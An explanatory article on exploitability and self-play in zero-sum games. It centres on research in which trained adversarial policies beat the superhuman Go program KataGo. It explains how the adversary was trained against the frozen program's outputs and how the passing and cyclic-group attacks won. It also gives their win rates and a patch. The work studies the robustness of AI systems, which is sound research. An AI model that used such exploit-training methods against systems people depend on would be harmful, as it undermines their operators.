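# Exploits of Superhuman Self-Play Agents and What They Show About Distance from Equilibrium

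## Background: zero-sum games, equilibrium and exploitability

KataGo, an open-source program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that wins most of its games against KataGo but loses to human amateurs. Game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do, has exact terms for the kind of strength KataGo has and the kind it lacks.

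Go programs have been stronger than professionals for about ten years. Lee Sedol lost 1–4 to a program in 2016 and Ke Jie lost 0–3 in 2017, both on even terms. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, won a three-game series against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, meaning that he had two stones on the board before the program's first move. PC Gamer covered the series in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), an account of the second game in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, puts the value of the handicap at about 17 points. Shin won that game by 4.5 points. He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

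### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Go, chess, two-player poker and rock-paper-scissors are examples. If a win counts 1, a tie one half and a loss 0, the two scores add up to 1, but subtracting one half from each score makes the sum zero without changing either player's preferences.

A policy is a rule that gives a player's move, or the probabilities of its moves, in every situation that can arise. For a Go program, the policy is the neural network together with whatever search it runs before each move. The same network with a deeper search is therefore a different policy and may have different weaknesses.

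A best response to a fixed policy is a policy that scores highest against it. It may play badly against other opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to play paper every round, which loses every round to someone who always plays scissors.

Suppose next that player 1 has to announce a policy first, including any probabilities in it, and player 2 answers with a best response. Player 1 does best to choose the policy whose worst case is the least bad. Reverse the order and player 2 faces the same problem. One might expect an advantage for whoever goes second, who after all knows the other's policy. In a finite zero-sum game with two players there is none, as long as policies may use chance. Writing v₁ for player 1's average score, and π₁ and π₂ for the two policies:

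max over π₁ of min over π₂ of v₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of v₁(π₁, π₂) = v*

The number v* is the value of the game. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. In zero-sum games, the equilibrium policies are exactly those that guarantee a player at least the value on average against any opponent. In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by switching.

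Two methods of training AI systems under supervision are games of this general kind. In debate, two AI debaters argue before a weaker judge, whose verdict sets the reward. In a prover–verifier game, a strong prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, which learns to accept only correct answers. In theory, both methods produce honest answers at an equilibrium, so the theory applies to a trained system only if training has come close enough to one.

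### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that standard. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the policy's average shortfall across the two sides of the game. The shortfall on each side is the game's value for that side minus what the policy gets there against a best response.

On the scale from 0 to 1 this becomes very simple. Let s₁ be the best response's score when it has the first move, and s₂ its score when it has the second. The frozen policy gets what is left, 1 − s₁ and 1 − s₂. The values for the two sides add up to 1, so the shortfalls add up to s₁ + s₂ − 1, and

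exploitability = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − 1/2

Exploitability is the average score of a best response that plays each side equally often, minus one half. It is zero for equilibrium play and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the best response wins every game from both sides. Averaging over the two sides also removes any advantage of moving first. Black may well have better prospects in some version of Go, but the game's value averaged over both colours is one half.

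Exploitability and approximate equilibrium describe the same quantity. If a policy with exploitability ε plays a copy of itself and the two alternate sides, each scores one half on average by symmetry. A player who switches to a best response scores one half plus ε. No other switch gains more, so the pair of copies is an ε-equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand. The table shows the expected score from always playing each move against an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%.

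| Reply | Against rock (40%) | Against paper (30%) | Against scissors (30%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.4 × ½ = 0.20 | 0 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Always paper | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.3 × ½ = 0.15 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Always scissors | 0 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.3 × ½ = 0.15 | 0.45 |

A reply that mixes the three moves scores a weighted average of the entries in the last column, so it cannot beat the best entry. Always playing paper is therefore the best response. It scores 0.55, which makes the player's exploitability 0.05. Every reply scores exactly 0.50 against a player who chooses each move a third of the time, so that player's exploitability is zero. A player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 0.5.

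### Beating many opponents is something else

Equilibrium play protects against losses but does not adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play uniformly at random. As Timbers and colleagues point out, this only ties on average with a player who always shows rock, even though the obvious response of always playing paper would win every time.

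A player can score well against a particular group of opponents and still be highly exploitable. Imagine a rock-paper-scissors club with ten members, eight of whom always play scissors, one always rock and one always paper. A visitor who always plays rock wins eight matches, ties one and loses one. Counting a tie as half a win, that is an average of 0.85, enough to top the club's league table. A visitor who chooses each move with equal probability averages 0.50. Yet the first visitor is as exploitable as a player can be, while the second cannot be exploited. If most members had always played paper, the first visitor would have finished at the bottom with the same policy.

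League tables and ratings describe performance against a population of opponents, and they assume that results put players in a consistent order. Results are sometimes non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. No rating list can rank all three correctly in that case. Wang and colleagues found this pattern at the top level of Go, where KataGo beats human players, their trained opponent beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the trained opponent.

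Match results can also understate how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to train an agent to play Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker in which best responses are easy to compute exactly. The agent was slightly more exploitable than one that picks its actions at random. They then matched it against a policy very close to equilibrium, computed with the CFR+ algorithm. That policy won, but by only about 30% of the margin a best response would have achieved, so the match result understated the agent's exploitability by a factor of about three.

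In games such as Go, which have no hidden information or dice, exploitability can fail to distinguish a program with one rare flaw from one that plays badly in general. Suppose a program always makes the same move in the same position, and the rules exclude ties. With perfect play, one colour must win. When the program has the losing colour, a best response beats it, as it would beat even a perfect program. When the program has the winning colour, a best response beats it every time if any sequence of moves can, and otherwise never does. The program's exploitability is therefore either 0 or 0.5. Timbers and colleagues likewise observe that in chess, a strong program that one clever line of play would beat is just as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Some randomness in the choice of moves, which KataGo's search has, allows values in between, but a figure near 0.5 still leaves open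 whether the flaw is one rare position or general incompetence. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how hard the exploit was to learn, for instance how much training it took.

### Why nobody can compute it for Go

In a small game the calculation is mechanical. With one policy frozen, the other player faces a one-player problem, and the solution runs backwards from the end. Finished games have known scores. One step earlier, if the frozen player is to move, average the scores of the possible continuations, weighted by that player's probabilities; if the responder is to move, take the continuation with the highest score. Repeat until the opening position, and the number that arrives there is the best response's exact score. (In poker the responder must also choose the same action in all situations that look alike from its seat, since it cannot see the other hand.)

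The procedure has to go through the whole tree of possible games, which makes it impractical for large games. Timbers and colleagues report that it takes 30 microseconds for Leduc poker. They call it barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and roughly 10^14 decision points. One processor examining a million of these a second would need about three years, though a cluster can divide the work. No-limit hold'em has around 10^160 decision points and Go about 10^170, too many for faster hardware to make the procedure feasible. For Go, a machine that examined a billion billion positions every second would need 10^152 seconds, while only about 4 × 10^17 seconds have passed since the Big Bang.

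Researchers can train an opponent against the frozen program and count its wins. No opponent outscores the true best response, so the trained opponent's average score, minus one half, is a lower bound on exploitability. If it scores 0.8 averaged over both colours, the program's exploitability is at least 0.3. If the opponent wins nothing, the program may have no weakness, or the opponent may have had too little training to find one, and the win rate is the same in both cases.

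### The rules of Go

*The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014) gives the rules in ten short lines. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version in their experiments because KataGo had trained with it at least as often as with any other variant. Black and White take turns placing a stone of their own colour on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black first. Stones never move, but they are removed from the board when captured.

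Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the grid, not diagonally, form a connected group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last of them, the whole group comes off the board, whatever its size or shape. A group that forms a ring has liberties inside the ring as well as outside, and the opponent must fill all of them to capture it.

An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is safe. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone played into the first of two single-point eyes has no liberties and is itself removed, because the group still has a liberty in the second. If a group has only one eye, then once the opponent has filled every outside liberty, a stone in the eye takes the last one and captures the whole group. Players call groups alive or dead accordingly.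 A dead group often stays on the board, since both sides can see that it is lost and neither needs to use moves on it. KataGo's rules also define a stricter category, the pass-alive group, which the opponent could not capture even if its owner passed on every turn.

No move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board. Without this ban, two players could take and retake a single stone forever, a situation Go players call ko. Under the ban, a player who has just lost a stone this way usually has to make a threat elsewhere and wait for the opponent to answer before retaking the stone. The ban also guarantees that every game ends, which is necessary for calculating a best response backward from the end of the game.

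A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that only their stones border, directly or through other empty points. White gets a fixed bonus for moving second, 6.5 points in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, and the half point prevents ties. Human players normally agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, but the computer rules have no such step. The experiments automatically removed enemy stones inside pass-alive groups and counted every other stone as alive. So a player who passes too early, leaving doomed enemy stones in a corner that is not yet pass-alive, gets nothing for the empty points around them.

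## How self-play trains a Go program, and when it is guaranteed to converge

KataGo started from random moves and learned without human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes its main early run, which took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Training has gone on much longer since then, and KataGo's training website listed 106 million training games in November 2026. The figures below come from the 2019 run, but the basic loop has stayed the same. The current network plays itself, a new network trains on the games, and the new network replaces the current one.

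### One training cycle

The network takes in the position, the last five moves and the rules in force, and has two main outputs. The policy output gives every legal move a probability. The value output estimates the probability that the player whose turn it is will win. A program can play well using the policy output alone, without any search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked is about as strong as a top-100 European player when it plays without search.

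Monte Carlo tree search improves on this by looking ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each pass, or playout, starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree. At every step it takes the move c with the highest total of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions examined so far after that move, on a scale from about −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(c) is the probability from the policy output, N(c) is the number of earlier playouts through the move, and N is the total for all the moves available at that point. V(c) favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula favours moves with a high probability but few playouts. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds it to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the estimate in the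 average for every move on the path.

The number of visits is the number of positions the program examines before a move. Users can set it as high as their hardware and time allow. At 4,096 visits, Wang and colleagues rated the same network well above the best human players.

In the self-play games, KataGo ran a full search on a quarter of the turns, with a limit of 600 positions at first and 1,000 later. On the other turns it searched only 100 to 200. The value output gets just one result to learn from per game, so games that take little compute are useful, but the policy output needs deep searches. Only the fully searched turns became training data. To keep the games varied, the program chose moves partly at random, added noise to the move probabilities at the start of each full search, changed the rules and board size between games, and gave 5% of games a highly unusual opening.

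Training then adjusts the network's policy output to match the share of playouts that each move received, after correcting for playouts that served only exploration. If the network gave a move 10% and the search spent 60% of its playouts there, training pushes the move's probability toward 60%. The value output is trained to predict who won. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player ends up owning each point of the board. Wu added the ownership target because losing a game does not by itself show which part of the board the network misjudged.

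The training positions came from a moving window of recent games, which held 250,000 positions at the start of the run and about 22 million at the end. After roughly every million training samples, a candidate network played 200 games against the current one. If it won at least 100, it replaced the current network and generated the next games.

Each cycle should help because the search usually chooses better moves than the policy output it started from. The network learns to choose those moves without searching, and the next search starts from the updated policy. According to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), the playout shares approximate the policy that best balances a high estimated value against staying close to the network's existing policy. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search in AlphaZero,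 the DeepMind program whose method KataGo follows, improves the policy as long as its value estimates are sufficiently accurate.

### What is proved about idealised self-play

Go is a finite game of perfect information, meaning that both players see everything. Backward induction solves any such game, giving the exact value of every position and a policy that no opponent can exploit. It works like the best-response calculation described earlier, except that both players take the best available move.

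An idealised form of self-play reaches the same result. Suppose that in each cycle the program calculates the exact result of its current policy from every possible position, then changes the policy to choose the move with the best result in each one. After one cycle it plays perfectly when one move remains. After two cycles it plays perfectly when two remain, because it now compares its options by their true values. Each further cycle extends perfect play back by one move, until it covers the whole game from the empty board. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, likewise describes self-play as provably convergent in zero-sum games of perfect information, but warns that in other games, such as poker, it may loop through strategies without converging.

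Self-play can fail to converge, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. Both players choose at once, so the game can't be solved by working backward from the last move. A program that always answers its latest opponent goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the previous one in every round, but its exploitability stays at 0.5.

Fictitious play avoids the problem by averaging. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that George Brown proposed it in 1949 and published it in 1951. In each round, both players choose a best response to the average of the other's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The table follows a game of rock-paper-scissors in which both players start with rock and keep to their current move when another is equally good, so they always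 make the same move as each other. Each row shows the end of a run of one move.

| Rounds | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Latest move | Exploitability of latest move | Exploitability of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Rock | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | Paper | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1, 3, 6 | Scissors | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 19 | 10, 3, 6 | Rock | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 31 | 10, 15, 6 | Paper | 0.50 | 0.08 |
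| 46 | 10, 15, 21 | Scissors | 0.50 | 0.07 |

After the second run, each run lasts three rounds longer than the one before. After 14,851 rounds, the average has an exploitability of about 0.003, but the latest move is no less exploitable than earlier ones. To benefit from Robinson's theorem, a player therefore has to play the average, choosing each move in proportion to how often it has come up so far.

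Answering only the latest opponent also produces each move a third of the time, but this matches the equilibrium only because all wins count equally. If rock's win over scissors counted double, the equilibrium would be 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors, while answering the latest opponent would still produce each move a third of the time.

Robinson's theorem depends on the game being zero-sum. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges. Even in zero-sum games, convergence can be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Yuanhao Wang, 2025) disproved this with a game that has ten moves per player. For every whole number k ≥ 2, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of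 Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a game with (k+1)² − 5 moves per player in which the distance shrinks only in proportion to t^(−1/k). For k = 8, each player has 76 moves, and halving the distance takes 256 times as many rounds.

UCT, an older tree search method of the same type, has its own guarantee that it will find the true value of a position if given unlimited visits. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that this takes at least exponentially many visits in the worst case. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* gives an example where the number of visits grows as a tower of exponentials, with almost as many exponentials as the tree has levels.

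### Which conditions KataGo's training meets

| Condition | Guarantee that needs it | KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|
| Finite two-player zero-sum game | Both | Meets it |
| Visits to every relevant position | Backward induction | Lacks it: about 10^8 games, against some 10^170 positions |
| Exact values or exact best responses | Both | Lacks it: estimates from a network and a limited search |
| Averaging over all past policies | Fictitious play | Lacks it: the newest accepted network plays itself |
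| Unlimited time | Both | Lacks it |

The relevant positions are all those an opponent could reach against the program. Many arise only after moves that look terrible, which self-play soon stops producing. A program can therefore play superbly in positions from sensible games but evaluate other positions unreliably.

An old Go problem shows how much the range of positions covered in training matters. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, has such unusual shapes that Go programs missed most of its key moves even when they were superhuman in ordinary games. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post by KataGo's developer, describes an attempt to fix this. KataGo trained for another week on the same 28 processors with almost the same learning method, but about 70% of the games started from positions in the problem. It rediscovered most of the surprising moves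 that human analysts had found and suggested new ones, which changed its evaluation from a 3-point win for Black, the best human answer, to a narrow win for White. Training separately on every strange position is impossible, and the post leaves open whether there is a remedy that is more general or needs less computation.

Noise in the search is meant to uncover moves that the network overlooks, but it sometimes fails. According to KataGo's documentation, an error can sustain itself if the search consistently undervalues some tactic, because the training window fills with searches that reject the move and its probability falls almost to zero. In one documented example, an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.008%. Training adds noise only at the first step of the search. Further down the tree, the 2019 formula starts an untried move's value about 0.2 below the position's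 average. At a probability of 0.008%, the search would first try the move only after about five million playouts had passed through that position.

Inexact values also occur in positions simple enough to solve completely. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested KataGo against an exact solver in such positions, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches.

KataGo does not average its policies over training. According to its instructions for running the training loop, the newest accepted network generates the games. The moving window mixes games from several recent networks, which smooths the changes a little, but older games drop out and the finished program plays only its latest policy. Backward induction needs no averaging, so the lack of it would not matter if KataGo could satisfy the other conditions. Because it cannot, a new network is not guaranteed to keep its predecessors' ability to beat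 every earlier kind of opponent.

### Does non-transitivity fade as players improve?

Self-play without averaging still works if beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, identify this as the assumption behind the method. It holds in a transitive game, where every agent has a rating and the difference between two ratings determines the result. In a purely cyclic game, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

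The size of the cyclic part among strong Go players is therefore a hard empirical question. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply stronger. Similarly, Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) compare the policies of a game to a spinning top, with skill as its height and non-transitivity as its width. The top is widest among fairly weak policies and narrows toward the strongest, which is a reason for optimism about self-play, because a highly skilled learner has few cycles left to get stuck in.

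Czarnecki and colleagues prove part of this by showing that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. In their construction, each player opens by filling its own half of the board in an order that encodes a number. Each then reads the other's number and looks up in a shared table which of them should win. The designated loser plays to lose, resigning if necessary. Sensible people would not play this way, and such policies belong in the wide middle of the spinning top.

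The narrowing is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested on samples of policies. For most games, they used about 1,000 tree-search players that searched to various depths, including some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium mixture of the sampled policies, removed its members as the first cluster, and repeated this with the rest. The clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank toward both ends. The evidence for Go came from 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, and even on the 3-by-3 board the strongest cluster had more than one member. The samples were also a tiny fraction of the possible policies, since tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 that behave differently.

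KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. In the strictest version of the spinning top, policies form layers, and every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in the lower ones. A cycle of three cannot span several layers, so KataGo, the amateurs and the adversary would all have to share one. This contradicts the combination of two claims: that cycles become rare near the top, and that superhuman self-play programs are near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues explicitly assumed something close to the second claim when they placed existing programs on the spinning top.

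The result is compatible with the model's narrow tip. A perfect Go policy averages at least one half against any opponent, so no policy beats it and it cannot belong to a cycle. The result also doesn't contradict the theorem about long cycles among weak policies, or the looser, cluster-based version of the model, in which a stronger cluster only has to at least break even as a whole against a weaker one, and a single weak policy may beat a single strong one. It is also compatible with the more modest prediction that typical strong players, as opposed to opponents trained to exploit one program, fall into a fairly consistent order.

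### Why level results between copies prove little

If new versions of a program stop beating old ones and the win rate settles near 50%, the training process has stopped finding improvements that work against the latest version, but such improvements may still exist. The even win rate doesn't establish that training has reached equilibrium, because any policy breaks even against a copy of itself, even one that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors.

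KataGo's 200-game test compared each candidate with only one opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, paper would pass such a test against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock against scissors, each by 200 wins to 0, with no overall progress. The ratings on KataGo's training website come from games against more opponents, but all are KataGo networks. If they all evaluate the same positions incorrectly and none of them plays toward those positions, the ratings will not reveal the flaw.

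Suppose a program misjudges a type of position that comes up in one in 100,000 of its games against itself. A 200-game match between two copies would have a 99.8% chance of never reaching such a position, and if it did, either copy would be equally likely to benefit. An opponent that could steer every game into such a position, playing either colour, could win them all. The program would then score 0.5 against its copies but have an exploitability of 0.5, the highest possible.

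## How adversaries were trained to beat KataGo, and how often they won

Reinforcement learning can train an opponent to steer games toward positions a program misjudges, even if the opponent does not know in advance what those positions look like. The opponent plays the program many thousands of times and earns a reward for each win. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced attacks of this kind with simulated humanoid robots. Its adversaries lay on the ground in contorted poses and beat self-play agents after less than 3% as much training as those agents had received.

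Wang and colleagues applied the attack to Go. Their main victim was the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating at the time. They estimate that training it took 56.6 million games and at least 15,881 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computation on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor.

### What the attacker could do

The victim was frozen, so it did not learn from the games it lost. The attackers could feed any position into its network and read the outputs, but they ruled out using its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this access. During games, the adversary placed stones or passed like any other player.

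The team tracked how much compute the adversary needed as well as how often it won, because anyone can beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer or by searching deeper before each move. They wanted an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo beats, because that pattern points to a specific weakness. A new program that simply played better Go would not have counted as an attack, even if it needed little compute.

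### Training against a frozen victim

The adversary's training loop resembles KataGo's, except that the adversary plays every game against KataGo, and its network learns only from the adversary's turns. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The tree search needed a larger change. In self-play, the search uses one network to predict both players' moves because that network plays both sides. Against KataGo, the same search would predict KataGo's moves with the adversary's network. Wang and colleagues changed the search so that it picks moves with KataGo's usual formula on the adversary's turns, and draws them at random on KataGo's turns, using the probabilities from KataGo's own policy output. The averages that guide the search count only finished games and positions with the adversary to move.

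Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins unless KataGo finds one particular reply, to which KataGo's policy output gives a probability of 3%. An ordinary search assumes KataGo will play its best reply, so its playouts gradually concentrate on the refutation and the trap's estimated chance of winning falls toward zero. The adversarial search instead samples KataGo's replies from the policy output, so only about 3% of its playouts go through the refutation and the estimate settles near 97%. This is a sampled version of the best-response calculation that can be done exactly in small games.

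However, the policy output describes how KataGo plays without search. When KataGo does search, it often chooses other moves, so the adversary's predictions underestimate its strength. A recursive version of the adversarial search avoids this by running KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of positions KataGo examines per move. With 600 positions per move in the adversary's own search and 4,096 in KataGo's, the recursive version would examine about 2.5 million in total. Both adversaries therefore trained with the version that uses only the policy output, and they used it in most test games too.

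The adversary's network started with random weights because, under its own rules, the team could not copy KataGo's. A random start also makes training more likely to produce a strange strategy instead of a slightly better KataGo. The network was small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with the victim's 40, and it needed about 1/48 as much computation to evaluate a position.

A random player loses practically every game against KataGo, so an adversary that starts with random play has almost no wins to learn from. KataGo's extra training targets helped, because an adversary can learn to predict who will own each point of the board even from games it loses. Training also used a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish networks from all stages of its training, so the adversary could begin against an early, weak one and move on when its win rate passed a threshold. In the longer of the two main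 training runs, the curriculum had 28 stages. The first 11 used successively later networks, all without search. The other 17 used the final network and increased its search from 2 visits to 131,072. The threshold was 50% at first and rose to 75% once KataGo began to search.

### The same idea against AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues developed a very similar method at about the same time to estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. Their search likewise queries the fixed opponent's policy whenever it is the opponent's turn. In poker, the search must also infer which hidden cards the opponent probably holds from how the opponent has played. Go has no hidden information, so the search doesn't need that step.

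They first checked the method in games where they could compute exploitability exactly, which is not possible in Go. In seven small versions of the card game Goofspiel and the pursuit game Scotland Yard, they trained responses to rough approximations of equilibrium play. These responses recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true exploitability.

In Go, Timbers and colleagues targeted two replicas of AlphaZero, which searched with 800 simulations per move. One learned its value estimates from the final results of games, as in the original AlphaZero. The other learned them from its own estimates 25 steps later, and won about 77% of the games between the two. But the trained response won roughly 40% of its games against this stronger replica, compared with 20% against the weaker one. Timbers and colleagues conclude that choosing between the two on match results alone would overlook the worst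 case.

The ranking is uncertain because both figures turned out to be far too low. When the researchers added a curriculum, raising the victim's search in steps from 1 simulation to 800, they got results of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations. On either reading, a win rate of one game in five may reflect the adversary's training more than the victim. The adversaries trained for 100,000 steps, an eighth as many as AlphaZero.

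Nobody has measured how strong these replicas are against people. Wang and colleagues used three chains of comparisons to estimate their strength, and the estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than the best human. KataGo with a deep search was a harder target, and because it was openly available, others could repeat the attack.

### The passing attack

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won because KataGo passed too early. The adversary secured one corner and let KataGo take the rest of the board, where the adversary left a few scattered stones. Human players would agree that these stones are dead, but the computer rules counted them as alive, so KataGo scored nothing for the empty points around them. KataGo had plenty of time to capture the stones but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, and its corner was enough to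 win.

This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search. Its training took about 92,000 games and 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the victim's training compute.

In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. It won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move in each game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network estimated the adversary's chance of winning from these positions at 98.6%, close to the 98.8% of games it won. Neural networks can therefore evaluate such positions correctly if they have trained on them.

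KataGo's pass was a real error, even though a human would also pass in a position like this because the game is won under human rules. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under the rules in use, and that they had switched off its optional settings for human-style passing. But the error is about how to end a game, and a small amount of search prevents it. With KataGo at 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15% with the search that used less compute and 88% with the recursive one. At 16 visits even the recursive search won only 8%, and from 32 visits on the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo.

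Simple scripted opponents could also exploit the weakness. A program that played random legal moves as close to the edge as possible won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. An earlier KataGo network, also without search, lost every game to an opponent that moved at random and passed when passing would win. An early version of the paper by Timbers and colleagues describes a Go exploit of AlphaZero that also relied on passing and end-of-game scoring.

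To stop the attack, Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves outside its pass-alive territory, the area that its unconditionally safe groups enclose. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The change had little effect on KataGo's strength in normal games. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits.

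The patch introduced a new weakness by limiting when KataGo could pass. In a standoff called seki, whichever side plays first loses stones, so both should leave it alone, but a player who may not pass eventually has to play there. The team discovered this when they trained another adversary, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network. It won by setting up one seki after another, but it lost to KataGo without the patch. Because an adversary's success against a patched program can result from the patch itself, the team tested their next attack on both versions.

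### How the cyclic attack developed

The next adversary again started from random weights and trained against the patched KataGo. It learned a very different strategy, which was to capture a large cyclic group that KataGo could easily have saved.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, looked through games from about ten points in the training run to see how the strategy arose. Early on, the adversary beat only weak KataGo networks, and Pelrine found no consistent plan in its wins. After around 220 million training steps, it regularly beat the final KataGo network when that network played without search. It gave up most of the board, let KataGo build one enormous group with few liberties (usually not a ring), and surrounded that group with ko fights and single stones that KataGo could capture at any time. KataGo often lost the whole group by filling one of its last two liberties to keep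 some stones connected.

Meanwhile, the adversary's win rate against the weakest KataGo network in its curriculum fell. According to Pelrine, this happened because the weak network often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group.

From about 270 million steps onward, the adversary mostly attacked rings. It still struggled against a victim with search until almost 500 million steps, apparently because its traps were too short: if KataGo's fatal mistake comes only one or two moves before the capture, even a modest search finds the capture in time. Late in training, the adversary began to set traps where the mistake came several moves before the capture, and its win rate against deeper searches rose. The strongest version had trained for 545 million steps.

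### A game from start to finish

In one of the games Pelrine analysed in detail, the adversary had White against the patched KataGo, which searched 1,600 positions per move. The adversary played poor, non-standard moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo's value output gave Black more than a 90% chance of winning, and a strong human would have agreed.

At move 20 the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead. Elsewhere the adversary kept to the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to Black. This may have helped the adversary later, because a player with overwhelming strength in an area has little reason to answer every move there.

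KataGo's stones formed a ring around the adversary's supposedly dead group. At move 74 the adversary started using that group, together with new stones outside, to surround the ring, which took more than 100 moves. During that time KataGo was far ahead and could have saved the ring with simple moves that, in Pelrine's view, even someone with a few months' experience might have found.

KataGo, playing Black, had its last chance at move 189, when one straightforward move would have saved the ring and won the game by a huge margin. It played elsewhere. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could no longer prevent the capture or make up for it.

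KataGo's value output typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games it first swings between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more slowly. KataGo makes this error because of how its network evaluates rings of stones, which the next section examines.

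The adversary wins or loses almost all its games by a large margin, because it gives up most of the board to set the trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a collection of game records from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, includes ten games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

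### How often the cyclic attack won

In the test games, the adversary examined 600 positions per move. The table gives the results Wang and colleagues report, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
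| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The adversary did at least as well against the original KataGo as against the patched one, so it was not relying on the passing rule. The scripted opponents that had troubled KataGo earlier had little success against the patched version.

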